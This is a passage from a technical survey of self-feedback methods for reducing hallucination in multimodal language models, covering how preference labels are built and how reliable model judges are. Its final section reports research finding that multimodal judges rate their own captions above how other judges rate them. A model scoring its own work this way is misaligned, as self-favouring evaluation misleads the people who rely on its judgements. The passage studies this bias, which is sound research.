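For the second part, the model completes the answer from that point by greedy decoding. A program extracts the objects from the completed answer and compares them with the list of objects in the data set. If every extracted object is on the list, the model grades the answer from 0 to 10 for logical consistency, fluency and lack of redundancy. If even one object is missing from the list, the grade is 0:

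$$r_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} \text{grade}/10 & \text{if all extracted objects are on the list} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The value of the new point is $r_{\text{proc}} + r_{\text{out}}$, a number between 0 and 2. The estimate $Q$ for a sentence combines the change in value the sentence brings with the average outcome of the sentences explored after it, so a bad ending lowers the estimate for the sentence that led to it.

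Suppose the partial answer is "The kitchen has an oven and a sink." For the candidate continuation "A clock hangs on the wall", the model gives a probability of 0.35 that every object mentioned is in the image. The completed answer includes the clock, so it fails the gate and the candidate's value stays at 0.35. Another candidate, "The wall above the sink is bare", gets 0.90. Its completed answer passes the gate and earns a grade of 8, which adds 0.80 for a total of 1.70. If the model had mistakenly given the clock sentence 0.90 too, that candidate's value would have been 0.90, still below 1.70.

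Chen and colleagues take two kinds of preference pair from the finished tree. The first pairs the complete answer with the highest total $Q$ with the one with the lowest. The second pairs each sentence on the best path with its worst alternative, provided their estimates differ by at least 0.05. The two texts in a sentence-level pair are identical up to the last sentence, which isolates the difference being judged, much as the human corrections in *RLHF-V* did. A round of labelling yields 120,000 pairs.

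The gate, however, relies on human annotation rather than self-feedback. The program matches nouns to COCO's ground-truth object list through synonyms, as CHAIR does. In the case of the mistaken 0.90, the human labels corrected the model's verdict. OSCAR therefore also needs images whose objects someone has already listed, although Chen and colleagues present it as learning from the model's own ability to check. Because the gate depends on this list, it does not check objects outside the COCO categories, or colours, numbers and positions, and it scores a true answer 0 if the annotators missed an object it mentions.

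An ablation by Chen and colleagues suggests that the model's sentence verdicts help considerably only when combined with the gate. In a single round on LLaVA-1.5 7B, tree search with only the sentence verdicts lowered the share of hallucinated answers on Object HalBench from 49.0% to 45.6%. With only the gated grade it fell to 44.0%, and with both to 32.0%. Part of the gain may come from training on nearly the same check that Object HalBench applies.

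As in RLAIF-V, OSCAR's value includes no reward for covering more of the image, and the grade explicitly penalises redundancy. After three rounds, the 7B model's CHAIR score on AMBER had fallen from 7.6% to 4.5%, but its descriptions had also become less complete, with the Cover score falling from 49.6% to 45.7%.

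## Labels from probabilities, image matching and deliberately worsened answers

RLAIF-V and OSCAR both ask the model questions and turn its replies into labels. Other methods build preference pairs without such questions. Some use the probabilities the model computed while writing, some use a separate model to measure how well the text matches the image, and some produce one answer under conditions that should make it worse and reject it for that reason. These methods avoid the many hours of claim checking that RLAIF-V needed, but their labels are useful only to the extent that the probability, the matching score or the way of producing an answer correlates with truth.

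### Confidence in the words that carry content

Before a language model picks a token, it gives every possible token a number called a logit, and a fixed function converts the logits into probabilities. *RLSF-V* (2026) presents a method that uses the model's own logits to measure its confidence, without help from people or a larger model. The model writes several answers to a request, and the method scores the model's confidence in each one, focusing on words such as nouns and verbs, where hallucinations usually occur. It then ranks the answers by score and uses the ranking to build preference pairs for DPO.

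A simplified calculation shows why the choice of words matters. Suppose the model writes two phrases about the kitchen photograph with an oven, a sink and a bare wall, and gives their tokens these invented probabilities:

| Phrase | Probability of each token | Average over all tokens | Average over the nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| an oven beside the sink | 0.60, 0.70, 0.50, 0.95, 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
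| a clock on the wall | 0.60, 0.30, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.53 |

The averages are geometric because the probability of a phrase is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The true phrase and the false one score almost the same when averaged over all the tokens. The model gave "beside" a probability of only 0.50 because "near" or "by" would have fit equally well, and the choice between them doesn't depend on what is in the picture. Averaging over the nouns alone clearly shows the uncertainty about the clock.

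Ranking answers by confidence works if the model assigns low probability to the details it hallucinates. The language prior can raise that probability. If descriptions of kitchens mention wall clocks often enough, the model may give "clock" a probability of 0.90 even when the image shows a bare wall, and the ranking would then favour the answer with the clock. A yes-or-no question about the clock at least gives the model another chance to use the image, whereas a confidence score reuses the computation that produced the error. *RLSF-V* reports results competitive with methods that use human or AI feedback, after training on roughly 10,000 examples. This suggests that enough hallucinations have low confidence for the signal to be useful, but an overall score doesn't show whether the high-confidence ones remain.

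### Measuring how much a word depends on the image

One way to separate the image's contribution from the prior's is to compute a token's logit twice, once with the real image and once with a damaged copy. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation*, build a training loss on this comparison. Their method, TPO, first mixes the image $v$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

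$$v_c = \sqrt{\bar\xi_k}\; v + \sqrt{1 - \bar\xi_k}\;\epsilon$$

The factor $\bar\xi_k$ shrinks as the number of noise steps $k$ grows, so less of the image survives. Write $q$ for the request and $\ell$ for the logit of a token. The dependence of token $y_i$ on the image is then

$$s_i = \ell(y_i \mid q, v, y_{<i}) - \ell(y_i \mid q, v_c, y_{<i})$$

If "oven" has a logit of 8 with the clear photograph and 5 with the noisy one, $s$ is 3. If "clock" has 6.0 and 5.8, $s$ is only 0.2, which suggests that the model would have written the word more or less regardless of the photograph. (Logits are an imperfect basis for this. A change of image can shift the logits of all tokens together, which moves $s$ without altering any probability.)

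TPO converts $s_i$ into a weight that depends on which answer the token belongs to, with $\sigma$ as in the DPO loss:

$$c_i = \begin{cases} 0.5 + \sigma(s_i) & \text{if } y_i \text{ is in the chosen answer} \\ 1.5 - \sigma(s_i) & \text{if } y_i \text{ is in the rejected answer} \end{cases}$$

A token that doesn't depend on the image has $s_i = 0$ and a weight of 1. The weights enter the loss through a corrected log ratio, which takes the place of $\rho_\theta(y)$ in DPO:

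$$\rho'_\theta(y) = \rho_\theta(y) + \sum_i \log \frac{c_i^{\theta}}{c_i^{\text{ref}}}$$

Here $c_i^\theta$ comes from the model in training and $c_i^{\text{ref}}$ from the frozen reference model. The two are equal at the start, so the correction is 0 and TPO begins as ordinary DPO. If training raises $s$ for "sink" in the chosen answer from 1 to 2, that token's weight rises from 1.23 to 1.38, which adds 0.12 to the log ratio. In the rejected answer, raising $s$ lowers a token's weight, and a lower weight reduces the loss. TPO therefore rewards greater dependence on the image in both answers, while the DPO part of the loss still makes the rejected one less probable.

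The model supplies the token weights in TPO, but the preference labels come from people. Gu and colleagues took about 5,000 pairs from RLHF-V, in which people had corrected the false segments, and discarded only the marks showing where the corrections were. Their comparison with plain DPO on the same data is informative because the labels are held fixed. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, the share of hallucinated answers on MMHal-Bench, as judged by GPT-4, was 61.5% before training, 58.3% after DPO and 51.0% after TPO. The benchmark has 96 questions, so the difference between DPO and TPO is seven answers. On AMBER's yes-or-no questions, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 77.5% with DPO and 79.3% with TPO. For the newer Qwen2-VL 7B, the MMHal-Bench rate was 29.0% before training, 28.1% after DPO and 18.8% after TPO, but neither method changed AMBER accuracy by more than 0.1 points. The weights seem to help, but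 the size of the benefit varies a good deal with the test.

### How CSR builds and scores answers

Calibrated Self-Rewarding (CSR), from Zhou and colleagues, combines the model's confidence with an outside measure of how well text and image match. It constructs its candidate answers sentence by sentence, using a form of beam search, a procedure that keeps several partial texts alive at once:

1. LLaVA-1.5 writes several candidate first sentences, with a penalty on similarity so that the candidates differ. A full stop marks the end of each.
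2. Each sentence gets a reward.
3. The search keeps the sentences with the highest rewards and also those with the lowest, and discards the middle.
4. The model continues each surviving text with several new candidate sentences, and the cycle repeats until the answers end.
5. An answer's reward is the sum of the rewards of its sentences. The answer with the highest total becomes $y_w$, and the one with the lowest becomes $y_l$.

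The third step keeps the worst sentences so that the search can find a thoroughly bad answer as well as a good one, both in the model's own words. The roughly 13,000 requests come from the parts of LLaVA's instruction data that ask for detailed descriptions and complex reasoning.

The reward of a sentence $s$ has two parts. The first is the probability that the model assigns to the sentence, given the input and the text so far:

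$$R_T(s) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} P(r_t \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

where $r_t$ is the $t$-th of the sentence's $N$ tokens. Zhou and colleagues call this the instruction-following score and acknowledge that it can overlook the image. The second part corrects for that with CLIP, which converts images and texts into vectors that point in similar directions when the two belong together:

$$R_I(s) = \max\big(100 \cdot \cos(\mathcal{F}_I(v), \mathcal{F}_T(s)),\; 0\big)$$

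$\mathcal{F}_I$ and $\mathcal{F}_T$ are CLIP's image and text encoders, and the cosine measures how closely the directions agree. The total is a weighted average:

$$R(s) = \lambda R_I(s) + (1 - \lambda) R_T(s), \qquad \lambda = 0.9$$

The CLIP model used for the reward is only partly external to LLaVA-1.5, which already uses a CLIP image encoder to process images. Zhou and colleagues chose the reward's CLIP model to match that encoder, so the reward mainly adds a text encoder and its training on captioned images. The drawback of this overlap is that a detail the image encoder fails to represent is missing both when LLaVA-1.5 writes the answer and when CLIP scores it.

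### Which part of the reward decides

If two candidate sentences about the kitchen have cosines of 0.28 and 0.25, their CLIP terms are $0.9 \times 28 = 25.2$ and $0.9 \times 25 = 22.5$, a difference of 2.7. $R_T$ is a probability, so its term can't exceed 0.1. The first sentence would therefore score higher even if the model gave it a probability near 0 and the second a probability of 1. By this formula, the model's own confidence could reverse the order only if the two cosines were within about 0.001 of each other. CLIP would determine almost every label, so "self-rewarding" would be the wrong name.

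The printed formula also favours answers with more sentences. Three sentences with a cosine of 0.28 each get about 76 points from CLIP, and four with a cosine of 0.25 each get 90, so the longer answer scores higher even though each of its sentences fits the image less well.

Several of the reported results don't agree with the formula as printed. The clearest mismatch is in the size of the rewards. Zhou and colleagues report first-round averages of 0.489 for chosen answers and 0.455 for rejected ones, but under the formula a single sentence with a cosine of 0.25 would already get more than 22.

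Their ablation points the same way. It compares average scores over all the benchmarks, which cover general ability as well as hallucination:

| Reward used | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 66.61 | 68.08 |
| Sentence probability only ($R_T$) | 68.46 | 68.12 |
| CLIP score only ($R_I$) | 67.49 | 69.23 |
| Both | 72.39 | 71.95 |

Removing $R_T$ lowers the 7B model's average by 4.9 points, most of the benefit of training. This suggests that the CLIP term doesn't decide almost every label, because if it did, removing $R_T$ would barely change the pairs and should barely change the trained model. A small part of the gap may come from extra training, since the full method's 72.39 matches the average after five rounds of CSR, and the average after the usual three is 72.09.

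The effect of varying $\lambda$ is a third reason for doubt. Under the printed formula, a difference of 0.03 between two cosines would change the score by 0.3 points even at $\lambda = 0.1$. A 20-token sentence whose tokens average a probability of 0.8 has a probability of only about 0.01, so CLIP scores would still determine most comparisons, and changing $\lambda$ should matter little. In the experiments, however, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 40.8% at $\lambda = 0.1$ to 28.2% at 0.5 and 21.0% at 0.9.

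The most likely explanation is that the experiments put the two terms on more similar scales than the formula does. Dropping the factor of 100 would not be enough by itself, because the two cosines would then differ by 0.027 after weighting, while the 20-token sentence would get only about 0.001 from its probability. Also correcting the probability for sentence length would bring the terms much closer together. The trained models' descriptions also did not consistently get longer. After three rounds, their average length had fallen from 89 to 83 for the 7B model and risen from 90 to 108 for the 13B model.

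CSR's labels thus probably reflect both sources, with an uncertain share for each. The outside source is still essential. Sentence probability alone improved the 13B model by a negligible 0.04 points, and the 7B model's results kept improving as the weight on CLIP rose to 0.9. The weak results for $R_T$ do not prove that confidence is a poor signal, however. $R_T$ multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a sentence, so it penalises long sentences and counts function words such as "beside" as well as content words such as "clock". *RLSF-V* tries to avoid this weakness by concentrating on content words.

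It is less clear why CLIP alone does so badly. A search guided only by CLIP may keep sentences that name the right things but read poorly, and training on them may damage the model in other ways. Such damage would show up in the ablation's average, which includes tests of conversation and reasoning.

### Answers made worse on purpose

A developer who can't reliably rank two answers can still make one of them worse on purpose. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Efficient Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models* that it is hard to get a model to produce better text than usual, but fairly easy to get worse text. The model writes one answer normally and another under a handicap, and the handicapped answer is labeled as the worse one.

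A damaged image or a misleading prompt can make the model give a worse answer. When the photograph is noisy, the model has to guess much of its content from its language prior. *Beyond Human Data* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method, STIC, that uses misleading prompts to draw hallucinated answers from the model and treats them as the rejected ones. Such a prompt might invite the model to mention objects that usually belong in a kitchen.

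The two handicaps don't teach quite the same thing. Suppose the model gives these answers:

- With the clear photograph: "A kitchen with an oven, a sink and a clock on the wall."
- With the noisy photograph: "A kitchen with a refrigerator, a table and a clock on the wall."

DPO will train the model to favour the oven and the sink over the refrigerator and the table. The pair provides no training signal against the clock, because the language prior put it into both answers. Damaging the image exposes objects that the model reports correctly from the clear image but guesses wrongly from the damaged one. It doesn't expose the errors that the model makes on clear images, which are the ones users encounter. Claim checking would count the clock against both answers here, but with more candidates it could find an answer that doesn't mention a clock.

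A misleading prompt targets the prior more directly. If it makes the model mention a clock that is not in the normal answer, the pair correctly penalises that word. If the normal answer also mentions the clock, the problem remains. In either case, the label rests on an assumption about the average pair, and the procedure does not check individual pairs.

Besides training on these pairs, STIC has a stage of ordinary fine-tuning that mixes ground-truth answers with the model's own text, according to Tan and colleagues, so others annotated some of its training data.

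### Adjustable hallucination with a CLIP check

Deng and colleagues replaced the damaged image with a dial. At every step the model computes two distributions over the next token, $t_c$ from the image and the request, and $t_u$ from the request alone. It then samples from a mixture:

$$t = (1 - h)\, t_c + h\, t_u$$

The hallucination ratio $h$ lies between 0 and 1 and stays fixed while an answer is written. Suppose "clock" has a probability of 0.1 with the image and 0.5 without it after the words "a kitchen with an oven, a sink and a". The mixture gives it 0.2 at $h = 0.25$ and 0.4 at $h = 0.75$. The distribution without the image still carries some information from the image, because it depends on words already written, such as "oven" and "sink". Even at a high ratio, the result is therefore a plausible description of a similar kitchen, which makes a more demanding contrast than a description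 of a different room.

LLaVA-1.5 13B writes two answers at different ratios, and the method initially labels the one with the lower ratio as chosen and the other as rejected. CLIP then scores each sentence against the image, and the method averages the scores within each answer. Averaging removes the advantage that CSR gives answers with more sentences by summing their scores. If the rejected answer has the higher average, the method swaps the labels. Finally, Deng and colleagues keep only pairs whose averages differ by an amount within a chosen range, since pairs that are too hard or too simple may be poor training data.

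The method swaps every pair that CLIP ranks the other way, so the chosen answer in the final set is always the one CLIP prefers. They present this reversal as quality control, but it means that CLIP decides every label. The hallucination ratio affects only what the candidates look like. The method is "judge-free" in the sense that no multimodal language model gives a verdict. As in CSR, the image encoder is part of the model being trained. Labelling this way takes very little compute, but the labels can reflect only errors that change a sentence's overall match with the picture. One wrong detail in a long and otherwise accurate sentence may barely change the score.

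### Questions and answers from unlabelled images

Most of these methods take their requests from existing instruction data. In SENA, the method in *Beyond Human Data*, the model receives only images and writes the questions too. Tan and colleagues start with 6,000 images per round and proceed as follows:

1. The model writes a question about the image. A second prompt has it consider whether the image can answer the question, and write a new one if not.
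2. Each image also gets a general request for a description, because the model's own questions tend to concern only the most prominent objects.
3. The model answers both with the clear image. It then revises each answer with its own description of the image at hand, and the revised text becomes $y_w$.
4. The model answers both again with a heavily noised image, which gives $y_l$.
5. Training combines the DPO loss on these pairs with a second loss.

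The second loss makes the revised description $y_d$ more probable, whatever the rejected answer contains:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\frac{1}{|y_d|}\log \pi_\theta(y_d \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the clear image with the request for a description, and dividing by the length $|y_d|$ keeps long descriptions from dominating. This is ordinary training on the model's own text, without any comparison.

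SENA comes closest of these methods to using no outside resources, but its images come from the collection used to fine-tune its starting model, LLaVA-1.5. The model had therefore already trained on questions and answers about them.

A one-round ablation shows how much each ingredient contributed. "Base pairs" match a plain answer to an unchecked question with a rejected answer from a noised image. The second to fourth columns come from AMBER's descriptions. Hal is the share of answers with a hallucination, and Cover is the share of visible objects mentioned. The last column is accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions.

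| Training | CHAIR | Hal | Cover | Yes-or-no accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaVA-1.5 7B) | 7.6 | 35.1 | 51.8 | 71.7 |
| Base pairs | 7.4 | 34.4 | 51.0 | 70.4 |
| Base pairs, checked questions | 6.3 | 30.4 | 50.8 | 71.6 |
| Base pairs, revised answers | 6.3 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 72.2 |
| Base pairs, alignment loss | 6.5 | 30.8 | 51.5 | 74.8 |
| All three additions | 5.6 | 25.2 | 51.6 | 75.1 |

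Contrasting a clear image with a noised one had almost no benefit on its own, and accuracy on the yes-or-no questions fell slightly. Tan and colleagues blame noise in the generated data. The result also fits the kitchen example, in which both answers contain the same invented clock. Each later addition helped, and the full method lowered the rate of hallucinated descriptions by ten points with almost no loss of coverage. The alignment loss improved accuracy on the yes-or-no questions more than any other addition, but it isn't a preference label, so SENA's results are only partly evidence about learning from constructed pairs.

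### How far apart the two answers should be

The developers of these methods disagree about what makes a good pair. Tan and colleagues argue that randomly sampled answers are often too similar in quality, so they revise the chosen answer to widen the difference. Zhou and colleagues object to pairs that the model can tell apart too easily. Using 500 examples, they compared rejected answers that LLaVA-1.5 wrote with ones that GPT-4 made by inserting errors into the chosen answers. LLaVA-1.5's rejected answers had probabilities close to those of the chosen answers, while GPT-4's were easier to separate by probability. They take this as partial support for the view that a model learns less from outside data, although they did not test this by training on each set.

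One objection concerns how much the two answers differ in truth, and the other concerns how much they differ in how likely the model is to write them. A useful pair combines a correct description with a false one that the model might well have given, so the answers differ greatly in truth but little in likelihood. The kitchen sentence with the clock, paired with the same sentence about a bare wall, would be an example.

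DPO's loss helps explain why the second distance matters. It compares each answer's probability with the reference model's, so an unlikely rejected answer starts with the same weight as a likely one. But lowering the probability of text that the model would almost never write has little effect on its output. The model can also learn to reject such text by an irrelevant feature. Given a heavily noised photograph, it might describe a grainy or abstract picture, and thousands of these pairs could teach it to avoid the word "grainy" while teaching it little about kitchens. In *RLHF-V*'s terms, the model would have learned a shallow regularity, $Y_s$, instead of the quality that the labels were supposed to teach. More noise makes this worse, and Tan and colleagues note that aggressive damage to images can make training unstable.

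Among the constructed methods, SENA adjusts the distance between the chosen and rejected answers by improving the chosen one, while Deng and colleagues vary $h$ and filter by CLIP score. RLAIF-V and CSR have less need to adjust it because both answers come from the same model given the same clear image. Their risk is instead that the answers differ little in truthfulness or that the labeller misjudges the difference.

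### What each method takes from outside

All of these methods need images that someone else collected, and all except SENA also take their requests from existing data. The table lists what else they use. SENA and RLSF-V need the least, but as a result neither has an independent check on its labels. TPO is the only method whose labels come from humans.

| Method | Who writes the answers | Who or what labels them | What else comes from outside |
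|---|---|---|---|
| *RLSF-V* | The model in training | The model's confidence in content words | Nothing |
| TPO, from Gu and colleagues | Other models, with corrections by people | People; the model in training only weights the tokens | Human corrections from RLHF-V |
| CSR, from Zhou and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, the model in training | Sentence probability combined with a CLIP score | CLIP |
| STIC | The model in training | The prompt: answers to misleading prompts are rejected | Ground-truth answers for a fine-tuning stage |
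| Judge-free method, from Deng and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 13B, the model in training, with its use of the image turned down | CLIP | CLIP |
| SENA, from Tan and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 7B, the model in training, which also writes the questions | The image: answers to noised images are rejected | Nothing |
| RLAIF-V 7B, from Yu and colleagues | LLaVA 1.5 7B, the model in training | LLaVA-NeXT 34B, claim by claim | The larger model's verdicts; a text model that splits answers into claims |
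| RLAIF-V 12B, from Yu and colleagues | OmniLMM 12B, the model in training | OmniLMM 12B, claim by claim | A text model that splits answers into claims |
| OSCAR, from Chen and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, the model in training | The same model's verdicts and grades, subject to an object check | Human lists of the objects in each image |

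## Checks of the labels: how often a model is right about its own answers

Researchers can check a preference label before training on it, either by asking people whether the chosen answer is the better one or by testing the individual verdicts the label is based on. The two checks can give very different results, because a model that misses most of its own false claims may still rank two answers correctly.

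### How often people agree with the labels

Yu and colleagues had people check pairs from several labelling procedures. The same open model did much worse when it scored whole answers than when it checked claims:

| Labeller | Procedure | Agreement with people | Pairs, if out of 30 | 95% interval, if out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | One score per answer | 66.7% | 20 | 49–81% |
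| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | Claim by claim | 96.7% | 29 | 83–99% |
| OmniLMM 12B | Claim by claim | 90.0% | 27 | 74–97% |
| GPT-4V | Ratings from VLFeedback | 92.3% | – | – |

The last two columns rest on an inference. Yu and colleagues print the percentages without a number of pairs beside them, but the three figures for open labellers are exact multiples of one thirtieth, as is the 83.3% for pairs built from the share of rejected claims. Samples of 30 are the simplest explanation. (The GPT-4V figure needs a different sample, such as 24 out of 26.)

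If the samples were that small, the results for claim checking and whole-answer scoring differ by nine pairs, which is unlikely to be chance. The results for the 34B and 12B labellers differ by only two pairs, so the table is weak evidence that a larger model checks claims better. The results from using the count of rejected claims and from using their share differ by four pairs.

Yu and colleagues also counted ties as agreement, which raises every figure. If people saw no difference in a fifth of the pairs, labels assigned by coin flip would agree with them 60% of the time, and whole-answer scoring would do barely better. An earlier version of the paper reports much lower figures for claim checking, 70.0% for counts and 58.0% for shares, but the same hallucination rates after training. A stricter rule for ties might explain part of the difference. Counts had higher agreement than shares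 in both versions, but the claim that about 97% of the labels are right is much less certain.

It is also unclear whether these figures measure self-labelling. The paper's experiments use LLaVA 1.5 7B unless Yu and colleagues state otherwise, so the OmniLMM 12B labeller in the table was probably labelling LLaVA's answers rather than its own. If so, it was less likely to repeat the mistakes it was checking.

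### How LLaVA-1.5 judges objects it has invented

Chen and colleagues tested a model on its own mistakes while developing OSCAR. They had LLaVA-1.5 7B describe 500 randomly chosen COCO photographs and used the CHAIR procedure to identify the hallucinated objects. They then asked the model about each of these objects, with questions like "Is there a clock in the image?" If it answered no, they deleted the object from the description. The share of descriptions with a hallucinated object (CHAIR$_s$) fell from 49.0% to 36.0%, and the share of object mentions that were hallucinated (CHAIR$_i$) fell from 14.3% to 9.3%.

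Chen and colleagues take this as evidence of what is often called a generation-verification gap, meaning that a model is more accurate when it checks a statement than when it produces one. The two CHAIR$_i$ figures show how many of the errors the model caught. Out of every 1,000 object mentions, 143 were false. Deleting $k$ of them also shortens the list of mentions, so

$$\frac{143 - k}{1000 - k} = 0.093, \qquad k \approx 55$$

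The model therefore rejected about 55 of its 143 false mentions (39%) and confirmed the rest. By the same calculation, 245 of the 500 descriptions contained an invented object at first, and the check removed every invented object from 65 of them.

LLaVA-1.5 is better at rejecting absent objects in general than those it has described itself. Chen and colleagues report that the same model has an F1 of 85.87% on POPE, where half of the questions concern objects that are in the picture. Even if it recognized all of those, it would have to reject at least about two thirds of the absent objects to reach that score. The difference is probably a selection effect, because the absent objects a model includes in its descriptions are the ones for which its encoder or language prior is most misleading, and a self-labeller has to judge those objects. A high POPE score is therefore weak evidence that a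 model can label its own answers well.

The researchers asked only about hallucinated objects, so their results don't measure how often the model wrongly answers no about real ones. A model that answered no to every question would have brought both CHAIR figures down to 0. The claim of a gap depends on that missing rate. If LLaVA-1.5 never rejected a real object, its verdicts would be right for 912 of every 1,000 mentions, compared with 857 mentions that were true as written. But wrongly rejecting only 55 of those 857 true mentions, or 6.4%, would cancel the advantage.

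### Why a weak checker can still label well

For labelling, however, overall accuracy is the wrong standard. A preference label depends on which of two answers has more rejected claims, so a checker is useful as long as it rejects false claims more often than true ones. Suppose it catches each false claim with a probability of 40%, independently of the others, and never rejects a true claim. It compares two descriptions of the kitchen, one with a single false claim and one with three. The number of rejected claims in each has these probabilities:

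| Rejected claims | Answer with one false claim | Answer with three false claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.216 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.432 |
| 2 | – | 0.288 |
| 3 | – | 0.064 |

The better answer wins if it has no rejected claims and the other has at least one, or if it has one and the other has at least two:

$$0.6 \times 0.784 + 0.4 \times 0.352 = 0.611$$

The better answer loses only if the checker catches its one false claim and misses all three in the other answer, which happens with probability $0.4 \times 0.216 = 0.086$. The remaining 30% of comparisons are ties, and RLAIF-V makes no pairs from them. The better answer wins $0.611/0.698$, or 88%, of the untied comparisons, so only about one label in eight is wrong even though the checker misses most false claims.

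The labels become less accurate as the answers get closer in quality. When one answer has one false claim and the other has two, the better answer wins 76% of the untied pairs. Accuracy also falls when the checker wrongly rejects true claims. If each answer contains ten claims, again with one false claim against three, and the checker also rejects 5% of the true ones, the share of correct labels falls from 88% to 76%. We can't tell from Chen and colleagues' test how often the checker rejects true claims, but the example shows that most labels can still be correct when that rate is low.

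The result of this calculation depends mostly on the assumption that the checker's errors are independent. Suppose instead that the language prior makes the checker confirm a wall clock in every kitchen, while it still catches other false claims 40% of the time. One description invents a bottle. Another invents a round wall clock that reads ten past eleven, which makes three false claims about one object. If the checker accepts all three, the second description has no rejected claims. The two descriptions then tie when the checker misses the bottle, and the one with the clock wins when the checker catches it. Every untied label is wrong, and DPO would train the model to mention the clock.

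Sampling more answers doesn't solve this problem. RLAIF-V compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of sampling a reply, so the same question about the same photograph always gets the same verdict. If the checker wrongly confirms the clock, it never penalizes the candidate answers that mention it, and it may reject the true statement that the wall is bare. The real rate of 39% could arise because LLaVA-1.5 misses false objects more or less at random, or because it reliably rejects some kinds of object and reliably confirms others. The CHAIR totals don't separate these cases, but counting the verdicts for each kind of object would.

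### Tests of multimodal models as judges

Benchmarks for judges give a model an image, a request and two answers, and compare its choice with a preference label, so guessing scores 50% on average. The answers usually come from other models, so these tests measure how well a model judges whole answers, but not how well it judges its own. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) was the first benchmark of this kind for multimodal models and reported that judges favour long answers. The later VL-RewardBench focuses on cases that are difficult even for leading models, and Multimodal RewardBench adds expert knowledge and safety.

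Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *MSRL*, compared a range of judges on the two later benchmarks. The first column of figures covers only VL-RewardBench's hallucination questions:

| Judge | VL-RewardBench, hallucination | VL-RewardBench, average | Multimodal RewardBench, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.9% | 73.4% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.6% | 62.4% | 74.9% |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 65.4% | 54.5% | 73.4% |
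| InternVL3.5 8B | 68.0% | 52.7% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 52.0% | 51.7% | 73.5% |
| InternVL3.5 8B, trained as a judge with MSRL | 78.2% | 75.9% | 80.5% |

Small open models perform close to chance on the harder benchmark and clearly better on the other. Their results on hallucination also vary considerably. Qwen3-VL is newer and generally stronger than LLaVA-1.5, the model used in most self-labelling experiments, but it does little better than chance on hallucination.

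The last row shows that training can make a model a better judge. In MSRL, a model first learns to judge from 400,000 text-only preference examples, then from 20,000 examples in which captions replace the images, and finally from 20,000 with the images. The 8B model's average on VL-RewardBench rose by 23 points. But its training used preference labels from outside the model and captions from GPT-5, so the result doesn't show that a model can become a good judge through its own feedback.

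A judge may also reach a respectable score from the text alone. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) ran the same judges with and without the image. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o scored 66.5% with the image and 65.5% without it, while LLaVA-1.5 13B scored 56.2% with it and 53.3% without it. LLaVA-1.6 34B did slightly better without the image (60.0%) than with it (59.0%). LLaVA-1.6 is another name for LLaVA-NeXT, the model family that RLAIF-V's 34B labeller came from. Its similar scores with and without the image are consistent with the poor agreement with people that Yu and colleagues found when their labeller scored whole answers.

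Zou and colleagues trace the problem to a preference for informative answers. They had GPT-4o label the more helpful and detailed answer in each pair as the more informative one, without seeing the image or considering correctness. As a judge, GPT-4o was 59 points less accurate on pairs where people had preferred the less informative answer than on pairs where they had preferred the more informative one. For LLaVA-1.6 34B, the difference was 60 points. Making the answers equally long reduced these differences to 45 and 37 points, so length explains only part of them.

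People preferred the more informative answer in 68% of the benchmark's pairs, so a rule that always picked that answer would score 68% without using the image, slightly more than GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Zou and colleagues balanced the pairs so that people preferred the more and less informative answers equally often, accuracy fell to about 55%. Some of the drop may reflect difficulty rather than bias, because pairs in which people prefer the less informative answer often depend on a small visual detail. But the judges could often identify that detail correctly when asked about it. In one example, a judge correctly said that the image didn't show a park's name when asked directly, but chose the answer that made up a name when asked to compare two answers.

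This pattern supports splitting answers into claims, because a yes-or-no question about one claim does not offer the labeller a longer or richer alternative to prefer. As another remedy, Zou and colleagues had the judge first correct the candidate answers against the image and then compare them with the corrected text, which raised accuracy by up to 9.8 points. Whole-answer judges favour answers that claim more, but counting rejected claims has the opposite bias.

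### Whether models favour their own text

Early work on multimodal judges also reported that GPT-4V favoured its own answers. Such reports are hard to interpret, because a strong model may rate its own answers highly because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) raises this objection for text models and measures the bias by comparing a model's judgements with separate "gold" judgements of each answer's quality.

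Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, use a different correction for images. Twelve multimodal models each wrote a one-sentence caption for 4,500 images, and every model scored all 54,000 captions, once with human reference captions and once without. Let $\Phi_{ij}$ be the average score that judge $j$ gave to writer $i$. The researchers standardize these averages twice:

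$$z_{ij} = \frac{\Phi_{ij} - \operatorname{mean}_i(\Phi_{ij})}{\operatorname{sd}_i(\Phi_{ij})}, \qquad \tilde\Phi_{ij} = \frac{z_{ij} - \operatorname{mean}_j(z_{ij})}{\operatorname{sd}_j(z_{ij})}$$

The first step takes the mean and standard deviation over all writers, which removes differences in how high the judges tend to score. The second takes them over all judges, which removes differences in how well the writers are rated overall. The remaining diagonal entry, $\tilde\Phi_{ii}$, measures how far a model's rating of its own captions exceeds the other judges' ratings of them. A value of 0 means that the model rates its own captions as the average judge does.

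All 12 values were above 0, both with and without references. If each sign were an independent coin flip, that would happen in a given setting about once in 4,000 tries. Without references, InternVL2.5 8B had a value of 3.03, close to the maximum possible with twelve judges (about 3.3), while GPT-4o had 1.08 and LLaVA-1.5 13B had 1.26. These values measure how much a judge stands out from the others, not how many points it adds to its own score. In one caption, Gemini 2.5 Pro described wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who was not in the image. Most judges scored the caption below their usual level, but Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it full marks, 0.24 above its own average on a scale from 0 to 1.

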